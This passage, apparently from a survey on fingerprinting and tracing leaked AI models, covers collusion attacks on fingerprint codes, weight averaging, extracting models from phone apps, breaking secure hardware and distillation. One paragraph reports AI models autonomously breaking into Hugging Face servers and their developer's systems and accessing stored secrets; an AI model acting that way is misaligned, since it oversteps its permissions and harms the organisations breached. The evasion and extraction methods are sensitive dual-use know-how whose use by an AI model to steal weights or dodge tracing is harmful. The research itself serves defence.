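Gábor Tardos found a much shorter code in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003). For each position, the vendor secretly chooses a probability $p$ for each symbol and draws every recipient's symbol at random using those probabilities. When it examines a leaked copy, it gives each recipient points for every position. In the version that Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, adapted to AI models, the points are

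$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \text{ for a match}, \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \text{ for a mismatch},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the symbol found in the leaked copy. If only 10% of recipients should have that symbol, a match earns 3 points and a mismatch costs a third of a point. An innocent recipient's score therefore averages zero ($0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$), whatever the colluders do, because their choices don't depend on the innocent recipient's code.

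A rough calculation shows how long the code has to be. After $m$ positions, an innocent score typically strays from zero by about $\sqrt{m}$. To keep the overall risk of a false accusation below $\varepsilon$, the threshold has to be about $\sqrt{2m\ln(N/\varepsilon)}$. The colluders have to use symbols that at least one of them has, so their combined score rises by some average amount $\mu$ per position. If $c$ colluders share this equally, each reaches about $\mu m/c$, which exceeds the threshold when

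$$m > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\,c^2\ln\frac{N}{\varepsilon}.$$

Increasing the number of colluders from two to four therefore makes the code four times as long, while increasing the number of recipients from 1,000 to a million, with the same 1% overall risk, makes it only 60% longer. Vendors can thus cope with many customers much more easily than with many colluding customers. Boneh and Shaw's own codes were roughly the square of the length of these.

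### Pooling copies to build an attack

Attackers who have several copies can discard every altered sign that fails on any of them. Suppose 100 signs fool copy 412. One exploits a weakness in the original classifier and fools every copy, while each of the others has an independent 5% chance of fooling any other copy. About 6% of the 100 signs would fool a victim's copy. If the attacker also has copy 17 and keeps only the signs that fool both, 21% of those would fool the victim's copy. If the attacker filters with a third copy too, the figure would be 81%.

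Real attacks have gained more slowly from added copies. Zhang and colleagues ran the first test of this kind, giving each buyer's copy different attractors. They assumed that the colluding buyers had recovered their copies' weights. The attack averaged the copies' outputs, searched for small image changes that fooled the average, and kept the images that fooled every copy in the group. Its success against a copy outside the group rose gradually and roughly linearly as the group grew.

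In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang and colleagues tried to flatten that line. They found that successful attacks mostly exploited either the attractors or the original classifier, seldom both equally, and that pooling eight copies made the attractors less effective. Their new design changes the attractors' weight $\alpha$ for each image. The weight is high when the original classifier's two leading classes have similar scores, low in the middle, and high again when one class is far ahead. In that last case, it is slightly below

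$$\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\max A - \min A},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two highest scores from the original and $A$ is the list of attractor scores. If the original gives "stop" 0.95 and "yield" 0.03, and the attractor scores span 0.8, the weight can be almost 1.15 without changing the answer.

With this design, the collusion attack's success on small photographs levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 95.1%, slightly better than the 94.5% with fixed attractors. A second attack, which followed the boundaries of all the colluders' copies, also improved more slowly than before. It couldn't handle more than ten copies for photographs or eight for traffic signs, so it is unclear whether its success would level off too.

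The 15% figure may overstate the protection against someone who can open the file. The method is partly meant to keep changing the attacker's target so that the search doesn't converge, and HopSkipJump's success rate against the attacker's own copy did fall from 97.5% to 44.3% on photographs. This could be a form of gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples without removing them. A recipient who deleted the attractors, as described earlier, wouldn't need anyone else's copy.

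#### Tracing two attackers from one image

Hu and colleagues used AND codes to assign each copy of a model a secret set of pixels to ignore, with a 1 in the code marking each ignored pixel. Two attackers each use their own copy to build an adversarial version of the same image, then blend the two versions. Pixels that both copies ignore should hardly change in either version, so they should hardly change in the blend.

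In the four-recipient example, copy 412 responds only to the first pixel and copy 17 only to the second. Suppose the attackers holding these copies each change the pixel their own copy responds to by 0.19 and the other three by 0.01, all in the same direction. Averaging their two versions gives changes of 0.10, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.01. The investigator scores each pair of copies by the average change over the pixels that both ignore. The pair 412 and 17 scores 0.01, the pair 230 and 655 scores 0.10, and every other pair scores 0.055. The investigator correctly accuses 412 and 17 because they have the lowest score.

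The project used ten copies, six ways of blending, and random masks covering about half of each image. These are the ranges across its datasets and networks, with the two-attacker figures averaged over the blends:

| Attack | One attacker, correctly named | Two attackers, both correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 91–95% | 56–67% |
| SimBA | 96–97% | 73–85% |

A random guess among the 45 possible pairs would be right 2.2% of the time. Averaging the two images left a clearer trace than taking the larger or smaller value of each pixel, probably because averaging smooths out the attacks' random noise.

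Identifying the attackers would be much harder in a larger fleet. With 1,000 recipients, there are 499,500 possible pairs, any of which might have the lowest score by chance. The method also requires the original image and the exact number of attackers, which determines whether the investigator should search pairs, groups of three or larger groups.

The need to preserve accuracy on ordinary images also limits mask size. Two random masks that each cover half of a 3,072-value image overlap on about 768 values, and three overlap on about 384. The smaller masks in Cheng and colleagues' code reduce accuracy less, but cover only 100 values each. Two of those would overlap on about three values, leaving the investigator almost nothing to measure.

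### Averaging the weights

Recipients who can read their model files can average the weights across their copies and post the result. When the copies come from the same original, the merged model often works as well as any one of them.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González tested a Tardos code against this attack. They trained 100 copies of a small handwritten-digit classifier to recognise the same 1,000 secret images, but taught each copy a different list of labels for them. With shared images, they needed an average of 18 queries to find a single leaker among 100 recipients, compared with 600 when each recipient had separate secret images.

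The marking assumption requires the merged model to answer with a label that at least one colluder's copy had learned. The assumption failed on 4.3% of the secret images when two colluders averaged their copies, 5.6% when six did, and 31.7% when two also pruned the merged model. The vendor still identified at least one colluder in every test, but needed more queries. Tracing required all copies to start training from the same initial weights.

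Much as in the simpler version of DeepMarks, the vendor also trained a secret projection of each copy's weights to point along an arrow at right angles to every other recipient's. If $c$ colluders average their copies equally, the result should line up with each of their arrows by

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}},$$

and with an innocent recipient's arrow by zero. That gives 0.71 for two colluders and 0.41 for six, so an investigator with the file can in principle name the whole group.

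#### Models trained by several owners

*Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* applies the same scheme to 100 data owners who train a digit classifier together. A coordinator gives each owner a marked copy and combines the changes from their training. This lets traces of one owner's mark get into the others' copies.

The plain version failed when owners pooled their copies. Using queries alone, the coordinator could not identify anyone in 497 of 500 random pairs, or in any of 500 groups of six. The secret labels seemed to depend on a few weak neurons that didn't survive averaging. The researchers therefore used dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training so that more of them have to learn the labels. With dropout, they identified at least one colluder in every group they tested, even after the group had fine-tuned the merged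 model or pruned 80% of it.

The threshold was set for a false-match rate of one in a million. For six colluders who had pruned the merged model, the coordinator needed 97 queries on average. By then, an innocent owner's score would typically be within about 10 points of zero, while the threshold was about 80. With access to the weights, the coordinator identified every colluder in the groups tested, using a threshold of 0.11 on the alignment $r$. These are strong results for up to six colluders, but the classifier was tiny and all the owners had similar data.

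#### Two copies of an image generator

Image generators with short fingerprints are much easier to disguise. The 2026 diffusion-model study tested four earlier fingerprinting methods by averaging pairs of marked copies. The merged models still made good images, but each colluder's fingerprint matched only 71–77% of the bits, down from 95% or more. At a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, the test recognised a colluder only 41–53% of the time.

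Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Two random fingerprints agree on about half their bits, and averaging preserves those. Each remaining bit could go either way, so each colluder keeps about half of them, for a total of 75%. The merged model therefore matches each colluder on about 36 of 48 bits, compared with 24 for an innocent recipient. If bits behave independently, the vendor has these choices:

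| Matching bits required | Chance of matching a given colluder | Chance of matching at least one of 1,000 innocent recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 70% | 65% |
| 37 | 44% | 11% |
| 41 | 6% | 0.03% |

The colluders have weakened the mark without erasing it. But a threshold low enough to catch them usually flags an innocent recipient too, and one high enough to avoid this misses most of the colluders.

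A longer fingerprint would solve both problems for pairs of colluders. With 480 bits, a colluder would match about 360 and an innocent recipient about 240. A threshold of 300 would catch nearly every colluder, with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of any false match among 1,000 recipients. But it is hard to fit that many reliable bits into a generator's images without spoiling the images. Larger groups also dilute the fingerprint further. With ten colluders, the earlier methods that the researchers tested matched only 61–64% of the bits, and with twenty, 56–58%.

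The researchers' own defence makes the merged model useless instead of trying to identify its makers. They add a small module to the part of the generator that turns its internal calculations into an image. In each copy, they reorder and rescale the module's weights and flip some of their signs, in ways that cancel out when the copy runs alone. Averaging two copies therefore combines unrelated weights. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, the merged model's score rose from about 24 to 79.5. Three other ways of combining the weights also ruined the images.

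Colluders might get around this by running both copies separately with the same random settings and averaging the two images. Each copy would still work, so the two images should look almost the same, and averaging them would mix the fingerprints. This would take more computation. The published tests cover only merged weights.

### Comparing copies before each answer

Several hosts can also keep their language-model copies separate and compare the answers to every question. If copy 412 gives an odd continuation and copies 17 and 230 don't, the hosts have probably found a secret test. They can then return the majority's answer, return the minority's, or refuse to answer.

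Nasery and colleagues assign secret questions to copies at random, which guards against this because any small group of copies shares some marks. They assume that the hosts must give any answer that all their copies agree on. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluders, the vendor identified a colluder almost every time once it used more than 2,048 questions, or about 500 marks per copy.

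This is because all three colluders have some marks in common. Each question is in a given copy with probability 0.243, so they share about $2{,}048 \times 0.243^3 = 29$ marks. Even if they hide all their other marks, each colluder scores 29. An innocent copy has about 7 of those 29 marks, and very few would have even 20.

The theoretical guarantee becomes demanding as the group grows. To identify at least one of up to $K$ colluders among $N$ copies, with failure probability $\delta$, the number of questions has to grow in proportion to

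$$2^K K^{K+1}\log(N/\delta).$$

The part that depends on $K$ is 32 for two colluders, 648 for three and 500,000 for five. In a Tardos code, it is 4, 9 and 25, although the constants differ. Nasery and colleagues expect groups to stay small because running five copies costs five times as much as running one. That argument doesn't apply to colluders who average the weights and run a single merged model.

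An openly released parent model would also help the hosts. The parent has none of the marks, so a host could run it alongside copy 412 and treat every disagreement as suspicious. The models would then never all agree on a secret answer, so the guarantee would no longer help the vendor. But the host would have to give up the vendor's improvements wherever they changed the answer, which might defeat the purpose of using copy 412.

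### Framing and forged ownership claims

Colluders who can't erase the evidence may try to make it match someone else. Boneh and Shaw call a code frameproof if no group up to a given size can produce an outsider's code. The four-recipient code has this property. For example, copies 412, 17 and 230 all have a 1 in the last position, so their owners can't produce 1110, the code of copy 655, as long as the marking assumption holds.

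Recipients who can edit the evidence freely can break that assumption. In the earlier masked-pixel example, the owner of copy 412 shifted the blame to copy 17 by changing pixels that copy 412 ignored. A thief who steals the vendor's secret directions could similarly train another recipient's code into a leaked file. Frameproof codes protect innocent recipients only while attackers can't find or rewrite the marks that their own copies share.

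They also offer no protection against the vendor, which knows every code and may keep every copy. *Asymmetric Fingerprinting* (Pfitzmann and Schunter, 1996) proposes a remedy for ordinary digital goods, in which the buyer and seller run a cryptographic protocol that leaves only the buyer with the marked copy. If that copy turns up elsewhere, the seller can recognise it and show a judge evidence that the seller couldn't have made alone. Marking a large model this way would probably take a lot of computation, because the vendor would have to embed the mark without seeing the finished weights.

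An accuser may also forge an ownership claim by choosing the test after seeing the suspect model. *FIT-Print* requires the answers to spell out a specific signature, so a chance resemblance between two models is not enough. *Hey, That's My Model!* (Russinovich and Salem, 2024) limits the accuser's choices with a cryptographic hash, a calculation whose result nobody can steer. The owner hashes the secret questions together with a list of possible answers, and the result determines which answer goes with each question. With ten questions and 256 possible answers each, a forger would need about $10^{24}$ attempts to find a set that matched somebody else's model by luck.

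A thief can still add a genuine mark of their own to a stolen model and claim to own it. A dated record of each party's secrets helps settle the dispute, especially if both parties also produce their original models. The vendor's original won't contain the thief's mark, but the thief's supposed original will normally contain the vendor's.

### Identifying a language model from its text

Sometimes the only evidence is text that an unknown language model wrote. In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, Cebrian and Telle prove that under some conditions it is impossible to identify the model with certainty. They treat each model as the set of all texts it could produce, and ask whether an investigator who keeps seeing more of the unknown model's output must eventually settle on the right one.

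Their simplest example uses texts made only of the letter x. Model 1 can write up to one x, model 2 up to two, and so on, while another model can write any number. If the longest text so far has seven x's, model 7, model 8 and the unlimited model could each have written all the texts. An investigator who always names the smallest model that fits will never name the unlimited one, but an investigator who names the unlimited model after a finite sample may be wrong, because a limited model could also have produced that sample.

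Cebrian and Telle extend this to fine-tuning. They assume that, for any finite collection of texts from a base model, someone could fine-tune a version that can still produce all of them but not everything the base model can. No method is then guaranteed to eventually identify every model in the resulting infinite family.

The proof doesn't cover a vendor with a fixed list of 1,000 recipients. If each copy could produce a different set of texts, an investigator who saw enough output could eventually tell them apart. But language models usually give every possible next word some probability, so all 1,000 copies could produce the same set of texts. Knowing only which texts are possible then wouldn't help the investigator tell even two copies apart.

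The result also allows for probabilistic evidence. Suppose copy 412 gives each of its secret answers 90% of the time and every other copy gives them 1.4% of the time. Each secret answer observed multiplies the odds of copy 412 over any other copy by about 64. Three independent answers multiply the odds by more than 260,000, which is strong evidence even among 1,000 recipients.

Cebrian and Telle also regard computation as a serious obstacle. They estimate that checking a text of 100,000 tokens against 271 known models would take the Frontier supercomputer about eight minutes. A vendor's task could be much smaller. Checking the same text against 1,000 copies of a model with 8 billion weights would take about a second on that machine at full speed.

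A bigger problem for the vendor is that the copies are so similar. Two copies that differ only in their marks assign nearly the same probabilities to ordinary sentences, so the vendor may not be able to tell, even from a long text, whether copy 412 or copy 17 produced it. The vendor has a much better chance of identifying the copy if it can find the service that runs the model and submit its own questions.

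## Which deployed systems let attackers read the weights

Whether an attacker can read a model's weights depends mostly on where the model runs. Anyone can download an openly released model. An app that runs its model on the phone stores the file on a device the user owns. A company that runs a vendor's model on its own servers also has the file, though perhaps encrypted. A customer who uses a model through a website never receives the file.

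### Openly released models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, because the developer has published the architecture and the weights. Developers rarely publish the training data as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

The best open models are now about three months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a capability index. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger, since laboratories may have had unreleased models with those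 scores earlier. The gap also varies by ability, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

Many developers use these models. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. But Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and OpenRouter's figures leave out requests that customers send directly to companies such as OpenAI. Open models' share of all use is therefore probably much lower than these figures suggest. Mozilla's survey also found that open models reached production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points.

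An attacker who has the file may still lack the hardware to use it. Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each, far more than a single graphics card can hold, and computing gradients takes even more memory. An attacker could rent a large server or settle for a smaller model. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model that runs on one card scores 23 points below the top of a widely used capability index, while the best that runs on one server scores 10 points below it.

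If a product runs an open model unchanged, an attacker who identifies the model can get the same weights the product uses. If the company has privately fine-tuned the model, the attacker can get only the original weights, although Tan and colleagues' jailbreaks show how useful those can be.

### Models inside phone apps

An Android app arrives as a compressed package that free tools can unpack. An attacker then searches for model files by their endings, such as ".tflite". In *SoK*, a review of the security of AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) regard this as one of the more practical attacks. The attacker can do all of it on their own phone and needs no contact with a victim.

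Researchers have tried several times to read model weights from real apps. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) is the best-known early study, and *NeuroDeX* (2025) quotes its main figures. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), another review with that title, repeated the test on newer apps. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent of the three tests and has the same lead author as the 2026 review.

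| Study | Source of the models | Left unprotected | Protected ones recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind Your Weight(s)* | Apps from three stores | 41% of apps with models | 66% |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards | 49% of models, or 34% without duplicates | 0 of 10 tried |
| Huang and colleagues, *THEMIS* | 63,121 Google Play apps, 403 of which had suitable models | 98% of models | 19 of 21 |

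The shares of unprotected models differ so much partly because the studies counted different things. The *THEMIS* search covered one format, TensorFlow Lite, and relied on keywords and standard file names. It would have missed well-disguised models, so 98% is probably too high for apps in general. Nayan and colleagues covered many formats and found about 16,500 model files, but only about 3,000 distinct models. Their tool read a larger share of the files than of the distinct models, which means developers tend to leave the most widely reused models unprotected. Many of those may be standard public models that nobody needs to steal.

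Even by the lowest of these figures, anyone who unpacked the app could read a third of the distinct models. Protection did not improve as the problem became better known. Nayan and colleagues found that the share they could read kept rising over the four years they covered, up to 2023.

One app in the *THEMIS* study recognises traffic signs and reminds drivers to obey them. It has more than 500,000 downloads, and its developer had not encrypted the model. Huang and colleagues extracted the model in 24 seconds, changed some of its weights so that it would misread a stop sign carrying a secret pattern (as "go straight", for example), and rebuilt the app around it. They intended the pattern as an ownership watermark that an app store could add for a developer, and the method worked on 327 of the 403 apps. An attacker could use the same steps to plant a hidden fault, though only people who installed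 the altered app would be at risk.

A thief can often run an extracted model in their own software. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool called DeMistify reused the models from 1,250 of 1,511 apps. It also reviews 71 on-device AI papers published from 2019 to 2025. About a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial examples, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defence papers dealt with model theft.

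These studies are good evidence about small models on phones. Most of the models in the *THEMIS* study were under 30 megabytes, far smaller than a modern chatbot. Reading a model is also not enough to harm its other users. Huang and colleagues point out in their review that phone users normally choose their own inputs, so an attacker with a perfect adversarial photograph still has to get it in front of somebody else's camera. Road signs are an exception, since anyone who can reach a sign can change what every passing car sees.

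### What encryption protects

Encrypting the model file stops someone from unpacking the app and copying the model. But the app has to decrypt the model before running it, which leaves the weights readable in the phone's memory. The attacker in *Mind Your Weight(s)* installs the app on their own phone, uses ordinary debugging software to watch it load the model, and copies the weights out of memory.

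When Nayan and colleagues tried the same tool on ten encrypted models, they recovered no usable ones. The reasons they gave had little to do with how strong the encryption was. Some apps wouldn't work with the debugging software or never triggered the model. Others required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account, which a local attacker might well have. The sample was also small. Even if the tool worked on a quarter of all such models, it would fail on all ten about 6% of the time.

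In *THEMIS*, Huang and colleagues recovered 19 of 21 encrypted models, while the older tool recovered 7. The older tool often returned a model without the information needed to use it, such as the required input format. Huang and colleagues filled in this information by recording the data that the app exchanged with the model while it was running. An attacker willing to study a particular app can therefore often get past encryption that defeats an automatic tool. Unusual encryption and custom software formats still cause difficulty, as the 2026 review notes, and they make it much harder to collect models from thousands of apps at once.

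Some developers compile the model into the app's program code, which leaves no separate model file to find. But the review describes a tool called REDLC that reconstructs models from such programs in a form that an attacker can train further.

### Secure hardware and how it fails

A trusted execution environment can remove the weakness in memory if the device decrypts the weights only inside the protected region. It can also control who gets the model. Oesch and colleagues describe attestation, in which the vendor withholds the model, or its decryption key, until the device proves that its software and settings are approved.

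Large models are hard to fit inside a chip's protected region. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a way to protect language models on phones with TrustZone, the protected region on Arm chips. One of its examples is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights stored at one byte each. The weights alone take about 8 gigabytes, which is all the memory many phones have.

Many designs therefore keep only part of the model inside. Some scramble the remaining weights before handing them to the ordinary processor, but an attack called ArrowMatch can undo this scrambling if the model has a public parent. In a simplified case, the parent has a row of weights (3, 4), and fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 4). The device multiplies that row by a secret factor of 10 and moves it elsewhere in the layer. The attacker sees (31, 40) and can match it to the parent's (3, 4) because the two rows point in almost the same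 direction. Comparing their lengths then gives a factor of about 10. According to the review by Huang and colleagues, ArrowMatch recovers the private weights of language models in this way.

Other attacks, such as CLKSCREW, Plundervolt and Starbleed, break the hardware itself. Starbleed worked on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a vendor can reconfigure. Vendors can encrypt the configuration, but Starbleed let an attacker read and alter it on two families of Xilinx chips, using only the connection through which the chip loads its configuration. Oesch and colleagues add that even unbroken, this encryption doesn't cover weights that the chip loads from separate memory.

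Attackers can also infer a model from the side effects of running it, such as power use and memory traffic. This can be harder than published results suggest. Nayan and colleagues reproduced the original results of one such attack, DeepSniffer, but it failed on models from real apps. They couldn't run another, DeepSteal, on such models because it supported only outdated hardware. A third review titled *SoK*, which focuses on physical measurements, also found practical limits in tests on a commercial AI chip. But hiding these side effects can add substantial overhead. One set of designs that Oesch and colleagues cite multiplied a combined measure of chip area and delay by about five.

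### Models on a customer's or partner's servers

A company that runs a vendor's model on its own servers is in much the same position as someone who has a model on their phone, but it has better equipment. Its administrators can normally read the servers' storage and memory, so they have white-box access unless secure hardware prevents it.

The two best-known leaks of language-model weights both came through authorized recipients. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them on the message board 4chan for anyone to download. Miqu, the Mistral model discussed earlier, was leaked by an employee of an early-access customer. Even perfect security on a vendor's own network would not prevent leaks of this kind.

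Cloud companies also host models for laboratories that keep their weights secret. Whether the host's staff could read those weights depends on the access controls and hardware, which outsiders can rarely check. Server processors from Intel and AMD, and some of Nvidia's graphics processors, offer protected regions meant to keep data secret even from the host.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed how a host could defeat this protection. In their attack, TEE.fail, they used a device costing less than $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Because the same data always encrypted to the same result at a given memory location, they could work out secret keys from the traffic. They recovered signing keys from software running inside the protected region on AMD processors, and the keys used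 for attestation on Intel processors. With Intel's attestation keys, a dishonest host could make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one, and the vendor would send it the model. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a host has but a thief on the internet doesn't.

### Models behind an interface

Someone who uses a closed model through a website or API sees only its outputs. To read the weights, they would have to break into the company, bribe an insider, or find a flaw in the interface.

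In 2024, Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI language models, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20 in queries. They exploited the detailed information about word probabilities that the interface returned. The other layers stayed hidden, so the researchers didn't gain white-box access. OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces in response.

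*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the think tank RAND, also published in 2024, describes 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of attacker. The levels run from amateurs, through criminal groups and insiders, to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND concluded that withstanding those operations would take much more research and investment. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened the protection of its weights against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but its policy did not cover state programmes that singled out the company.

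These are judgements about who might try to steal weights, and few such thefts have become public. One occurred in October 2022, when an intruder got into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells text and image generation as an online service. Its image models, which the company had never distributed, soon circulated as a free download.

Some break-ins exposed data other than model weights. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of the company's designs, but had not reached the systems that held its models. In 2021, intruders gained access to 150,000 live cameras belonging to customers of the security company Verkada, along with audio recordings and Wi-Fi passwords. Oesch and colleagues use that case to show how weak network security can undermine AI devices. The harm came from the exposed images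 and passwords and didn't require access to a model's weights.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, disclosed an autonomous attack on its systems. A few days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

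Exposed "secrets" are usually passwords and access keys. A key may open the storage where a company keeps its weights, so the exposure is serious, but it doesn't establish that anyone copied a model. A company that finds such a breach can replace its keys within hours, but it can't revoke copied weights, because anyone who has the file can keep using it.

### Copying a model through its answers

The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Training a model on another model's outputs in this way does not give a company access to the original's weights. The company has white-box access only to its own model, which may have a different architecture and number of weights.

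The copy can be very good at the original's tasks and still be a poor guide to its weaknesses. Take the four-pixel classifier from the beginning, which computes $3a - 2b + c - 4d$ and answers "stop sign" if the result is above zero. Suppose that $a$ and $c$ are equally bright in every ordinary photograph. A copy trained on the classifier's scores for such photographs might learn

$$5a - 2b - c - 4d.$$

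When $a = c$, both formulas give the same score, so the copy looks perfect. But their slopes differ, and the slope for $c$ has the opposite sign.

Now take an image with brightnesses 0.6, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.2, which both models score at 0.9. As before, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1:

| Attack built with | Change to $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ | Copy's score | Original's score |
|---|---|---|---|
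| The original's weights | −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | −0.1 | **−0.1** |
| The copy's weights | −0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | −0.3 | **0.1** |

The attack built with the copy's weights fools the copy by a wide margin but does not change the original's answer. The attacker pushed $c$ the wrong way because they could not learn from the ordinary photographs what the original does when $a$ and $c$ differ.

An attacker who can query the original model with any image could find the true slopes by changing one pixel at a time. This is easy when the image has four pixels and the model returns full scores. A real image takes far more queries, and a language model's interface usually returns only text, not scores.

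How well a surrogate can replace the real weights depends on how the attacker made it and what else the attacker can do. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on phone models, attacks using surrogates did far worse than attacks using the models' own weights. Surrogates are more useful when combined with queries. In Hong and colleagues' tests, starting from a separately trained phone model more than doubled the success rate of a query attack on the server model.

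Success in copying a model through queries also depends on the attacker's training data. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2024) found that having data like the victim's mattered more than the method of choosing queries. The attacker in the four-pixel example had realistic data but too little variety. Suitable data for copying a traffic-sign classifier would be fairly easy to get, since anyone can photograph road signs, but data for a rare-disease classifier would be much harder.

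Jailbreaks may need less precision than altered images. Tan and colleagues' prompts often worked even on versions of an unrelated language model, so prompts developed on a distilled copy might work at least as well on the original. None of these experiments tested a copy distilled on the scale that the US agencies describe. The agencies accused Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and other companies. If the accusation is right, Kimi, the leading open-weight model, partly imitates closed American models, and anyone can download it and use it as a surrogate for them.

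### What practitioners say outsiders can reach

App studies and known leaks don't reveal how often companies let outsiders see their models. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked the people who build them. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners filled in an anonymous questionnaire, 201 of them completely. Most worked for companies with headquarters in Europe or North America, and about half had models in production. They reported that third parties had access to the following:

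| What third parties can reach | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 49.1% |
| The chance to submit inputs | 39.5% |
| The model itself | 7.7% |
| The training data | 6.6% |
| The weights | 4.8% |
| Both the model and the chance to submit inputs | 4.1% |

Grosse and colleagues count the last row as exposure to white-box adversarial examples. Exposure to black-box attacks was far more common, at 34.6%. They conclude that all the attacks they considered are possible in practice, but that researchers are often too generous to the attacker.

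The low figure for weights partly reflects skipped questions. Only 70.5% of participants said whether outsiders could reach the weights, and 6.8% of those said they could. More importantly, the survey counted clients, like employees, as people "within a company" rather than as third parties. The recipient of copy 412 is a client, so a vendor that sends its classifier to 1,000 customers and nobody else could truthfully have answered that no third party had access.

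Participants could also report only the access they knew about. An app developer who considers a model private might answer "no access" even though anyone could unpack the app and read the model, and most developers in the *THEMIS* sample had left their models readable in this way. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real threat may be higher for this reason. In their data, practitioners' security knowledge had no measurable relationship with whether outsiders could access the model or its weights.

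Black-box research also differed from practice. In 25 of 40 papers on copying a model through queries, the attack required between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12% of participants reported limits in that range. Participants more often reported allowing no queries (36.5%), fewer than 100 (about 16%), or an unlimited number (about 16%).

In the survey, 48.1% of participants said they had fine-tuned somebody else's model. If that model was open, an attacker could read its weights even though the company kept its own version secret. The survey's 4.8% figure leaves out this partial exposure, which could affect many more systems than direct access to the weights. This exposure has probably grown since 2023, given how many developers now use open models.

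## When it is right to assume a white-box attacker

Few companies in Grosse and colleagues' survey said that outsiders could read their weights. Researchers who propose a defence nevertheless usually test it against someone who can. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A defence shouldn't depend on a secret that may get out.
2. A model's weights may get out while the model is still in use.
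3. A defence that stops an attacker who has the weights also stops attackers who don't.
4. Overestimating the attacker costs less than underestimating them.

The argument for assuming a white-box attacker is convincing for a traffic-sign classifier that a vendor ships to 1,000 recipients, but much weaker for a spam filter that nobody outside the company can query.

### Whether weights can serve as a key

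Kerckhoffs' principle dates from 1883 and concerned military ciphers. An army had to expect the enemy to capture its equipment, so the secrecy of its messages had to depend on a key the army could change afterwards. *The Taboo Trap* (2018), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, describes the principle as requiring a system to "withstand enemy capture".

Researchers who invoke the principle agree that the attacker should know how the defence works, but they disagree about whether the attacker should also have the weights. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024), which studies classifiers that recognise web addresses invented by malware, infers directly from the principle that the attacker has every weight. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that an attacker who knows the defence and the training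 process, but not the resulting weights, also fits the principle, and recommends testing against both kinds of attacker. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) builds a defence around a secret key and excludes white-box attackers from its threat model, because the principle allows a defender to keep a key secret.

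The principle therefore justifies the white-box assumption only if the weights can't serve as a key. A closed model's weights meet only one of Carlini and colleagues' two conditions for a secret, because they are hard to extract but may take months of training to replace. A shipped model's weights can't serve as a key either, because every recipient already has them.

*The Taboo Trap* suggests giving the mass-market and industrial versions of a product different keys, so that attacks built on one fail on the other. The same reasoning applies when a vendor gives each recipient a different copy of a model. The recipient of copy 412 can inspect everything in it but hasn't seen copy 17, so whatever makes copy 17 different can serve as a key against them, while nothing in copy 412 can. A vendor who follows Kerckhoffs's principle should therefore assume that attackers have white-box access to their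 own copy, but not necessarily to the victim's.

Secrecy can still help a defender in practice. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, some of which had defences against adversarial examples. The attackers used surrogate models to build their images. Against undefended classifiers of small photographs, attacks built on undefended surrogates reduced accuracy by about 49 percentage points more than attacks built on defended ones. Against defended classifiers, attacks built on defended surrogates did better, but only by about 5 points.

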